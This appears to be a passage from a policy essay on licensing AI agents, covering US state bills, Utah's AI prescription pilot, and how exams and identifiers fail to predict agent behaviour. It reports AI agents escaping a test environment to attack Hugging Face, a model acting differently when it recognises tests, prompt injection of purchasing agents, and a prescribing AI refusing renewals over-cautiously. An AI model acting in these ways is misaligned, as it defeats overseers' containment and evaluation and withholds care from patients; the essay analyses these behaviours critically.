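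Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) traces an Iowa House bill to the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* argues for regulating the service instead of its code, so that an AI that acts like a doctor would have a doctor's licence and insurance. This works well for software that changes, because the same standard applies whichever model is running. But bad results appear only after patients have been treated. A lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained human to remain as a safety check. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) shows no progress beyond committee, and a similar bill in Idaho got no further than a House committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Services* (2026).

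### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has waived existing laws for particular companies instead of creating a new licence. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not handle controlled drugs or change a patient's treatment.

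The system's autonomy is due to increase over three phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise every renewal. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had also found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse.

The state's medical licensing board had no say in the pilot. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), its members learned of the launch from the news, and in March 11 of them asked the state to halt the pilot. Five AI specialists oversee it, none of them doctors. Bressman told the reporter that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene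 (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

The state has since published five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes as mostly favourable. The main figure, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, is that the first or second doctor to review a renewal found it appropriate in 97% of cases. This count is generous because one favourable opinion was enough. For example, the total would be 97% if the first doctor had approved 90% of renewals and the second had approved 70% of the rest.

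The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases. Doctors who reviewed the refusals made for clinical reasons thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of them, or at most about 9% of all requests. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the published results describe the system before any tuning. If doctors stop checking each renewal at about the time the system is tuned, nobody will know whether the 97% still applies.

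Utah has kept expanding the experiment. In October, it approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Four companies now have pilots, and two large health systems have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

California has taken a very different approach. Its law AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI from falsely implying that it holds a health licence, for instance by calling itself a doctor. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains that the law covers both how the AI presents itself and how companies advertise it. Iowa's bill would require an L3 service to get patients to acknowledge that the state had licensed their "autonomous AI provider". The two measures could coexist, since California forbids only false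 claims. But California's lawmakers evidently worry that a title will lead patients to trust a system more than they should, and an official licence could have the same effect.

### What exactly would hold the licence?

| Scheme | Who holds the permission? | What comes first? | What can the authority do later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovell's sketch | The agent's user | An identity check | Revoke the licence for fraud |
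| AI AGENT Act | The agent's provider | Registration, possibly by self-declaration | Deregister the provider |
| Bressman and colleagues' proposal | The AI system | Exams and a supervised pilot | Order changes, suspend or revoke |
| Iowa's bill | The company running the service | Insurance, background checks and, for L3, performance benchmarks | Restrict, suspend or revoke |
| Utah's pilot | The company | An agreement with the state | Require changes |

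Licensing drivers works partly because the person who passes the test is the person who later drives. An AI agent combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, any of which can change overnight, so the agent in use may not be the one that was tested.

| Part | Example of a change | Who usually makes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model replaces the old one | The developer or the agent's provider |
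| Instructions | "Choose the cheapest supplier" becomes "choose the fastest" | The provider or the user |
| Tools | The agent gains access to a bank account | The provider or the user |
| Memory | The agent notes that a supplier delivers late | The agent, while it works |

A provider can also start 500 copies of an agent for a busy morning and delete them by lunchtime. Licensing each copy would mean issuing and cancelling 500 licences within hours. If one licence covered them all, misconduct by one copy could stop the other 499, which would be excessive if the problem came from that copy's memory. The provider may already have deleted that copy along with the evidence.

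Individual licences are even less useful when agents act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. Suspending one agent's licence would have achieved almost nothing. An authority would need to deal with the model the agents shared and the company that failed to contain them.

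### A purchasing agent gets a new model

Suppose 400 restaurants use the same purchasing agent. It is licensed to place orders of up to £2,000 with approved suppliers because it made only two serious mistakes in 1,000 simulated orders. The provider then replaces the model with a newer one that costs less and does better on general tests. The agent keeps its name, login, instructions and memory.

At one restaurant, the memory includes the note "ignore low-stock warnings for oil", which the agent wrote while a sensor was broken. The old model checked the age of such notes before following them, but the new one doesn't, so the kitchen runs out of oil. At another restaurant, the new model applies the instruction "keep two weeks' stock" to fresh fish.

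If each restaurant places ten orders a day and the rate of serious mistakes rises from 0.2% to 1%, the fleet will make 40 of them a day instead of eight. The licence's limits won't stop these mistakes, because every order is under £2,000 and goes to an approved supplier.

If the provider holds the licence, as it would hold its registration under Warner's bill, the licence stays valid and the authority may never hear about the new model. If the licence belongs to a particular model, it lapses overnight, and 400 restaurants can't order food in the morning unless the old model is still running. If each agent has its own licence, the authority has to arrange 400 exams, most of them nearly identical.

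As with a robotaxi fleet, it would be better for the provider to hold a licence that names the approved version. Before changing the model, the provider would have to put the new one through the exam, using memories from some real restaurants as well as empty ones. An agent with an empty memory would have passed without anyone discovering the problem with the oil. The provider could then try the new model in ten restaurants before installing it in the other 390.

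However, many providers rent their model from a larger developer, which may retire the old version before the exam is finished. A licensing authority could require providers to have a contract that guarantees enough notice.

Iowa's bill would help investigators after a change like this by requiring companies to store an unalterable copy of every version they use, including the model's weights and the instructions given to it. But the bill doesn't list memory among the things to be stored. Companies would also have to keep each copy for only two years after first using that version, so they could delete the record of a version that was still treating patients. A company that rents its model probably couldn't comply, since developers of commercial models rarely hand over the weights.

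### What could an agent's identifier fix?

Warner's bill would have the US standards agency, NIST, find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, limiting the authority its user gives it, and revoking that authority in real time. A wholesaler could then confirm that a restaurant had authorised the agent, that the order was within the agent's limit, and that nobody had withdrawn permission. Complaints from different wholesalers about one provider could go into the same file.

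An identifier can't show how the agent will behave. It may stay the same when the model changes, just as a car's RXSWIN can stay the same after retraining that the manufacturer considers unimportant. If engineers calculated the identifier from all of the agent's files, any change would alter it, but an agent that updated its memory after each order would then have ten new identifiers a day. The wholesaler couldn't tell a new model from a note about a late fish delivery. Separate identifiers for the accountable person, the model and the instructions would be more useful, with changes to memory kept in a log.

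A genuine identifier also doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which an agent treats outside text, such as text on a web page, as instructions from its user. A dishonest seller could use this to make the agent buy something, and the agent would present a valid credential when it paid. Criminals might also steal the credential and use it for their own agent.

### Would an exam predict how an agent behaves?

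AI models have achieved passing scores on written questions from American medical licensing exams since 2023. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps members of the public who use the models. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the three models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked.

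The failures occurred partly because people left out important details and didn't always accept the models' correct suggestions. Today's models are much stronger than those in that study, which included GPT-4o, and may ask better questions. But a written exam supplies all the relevant facts, so it can't show whether a model would ask for them. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients didn't predict the failures either.

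Utah's results have a similar gap, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had started another medicine and the AI never asked about it, the doctors might have approved the renewal too. The supervised "residency" that Bressman and colleagues propose is therefore more valuable than the exams they propose, as long as supervisors speak to some of the patients themselves.

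A model may also behave differently because it recognises an exam. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Yet when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so it would have done well in a written ethics exam.

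The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. The improvement may be real, since a model can mention a test without changing what it does. But an examiner can't tell from these two facts how much safer the newer models would be at work. Let *a* be the share of exam tasks that a model recognises as tests, *t* its rate of misconduct in those tasks and *r* its rate when it thinks a task is real. The examiner will observe:

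misconduct in the exam = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognises as part of an exam (*t*) and 5% of all other tasks (*r*). If it recognises 60% of the exam tasks, it will misbehave in 2.6% of them. A successor with the same *t* and *r* that recognises 90% will misbehave in 1.4%, although it is no safer in use.

Checks after the exam could catch agents that behave well only during it, as penalty points do with drivers. An auditor could review last month's orders, which the agent handled before anyone had chosen them for the audit. Examiners could also build exam tasks from real cases and mix them into ordinary work, though they would have to make sure that a fake order didn't result in a real delivery.

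### Who would gain from a licence?

Licences can protect established companies from competition. Suppose an exam, legal advice and insurance together cost $500,000 a year. A company with a million customers would pay 50 cents per customer, while a start-up with 1,000 would pay $500. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when the head of a leading AI company asks for licensing, as Altman did. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which favours free markets, objected to Idaho's bill because it would give a new board extensive power over AI medical services.

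Existing professions can also use licensing to keep out competitors. Doctors know more than most people about the dangers of automatic prescriptions, but they have income to lose. Iowa's bill tries to prevent overregulation by requiring a two-thirds board vote and evidence of a risk to patients for any rule that materially restricts AI services. These requirements could make it too hard to respond to an emerging danger. Lower fees for small companies and a published exam standard would deal with the cost of licensing more directly. Warner's bill might even help start-ups, because large platforms would have to admit the start-ups' agents.

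A register kept by the FTC could also be open to political influence. Goodman points out that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which makes the FTC less independent.

### Evasion and open-weight models

An unlicensed agent can often avoid detection by pretending to be a person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't address agents that control a user's own browser. Such an agent would log in with the user's password, click the same buttons the user would, and never reach the interface where platforms check registration.

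Licensing works better where someone already checks for permission. A pharmacist won't dispense a prescription drug without a valid prescription, so an unlicensed AI can't do much with its diagnosis without a human prescriber's help. Banks could likewise refuse large payments from agents without a credential. A licence would be far harder to enforce for agents that only give advice, because people can use the advice without a third party having to accept a document from the agent.

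Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to license. The owner of a copy can change it, remove its safeguards and run it in another country. No authority can recall it, so a licence attached to the model itself would have little effect. Critics of licensing also object that the state would ultimately have to enforce it with fines or prison, which seems excessive for software that people run at home.

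Both problems are smaller if the licence covers an activity instead of a model. Iowa's bill wouldn't apply to people who develop, own or privately run an AI model, as long as nobody markets or uses it for patient care. Warner's draft would cover private use, because it counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. Someone with an open-weight model on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the model could order groceries through a large platform's official interface. Most people would probably let the model use their browser instead.
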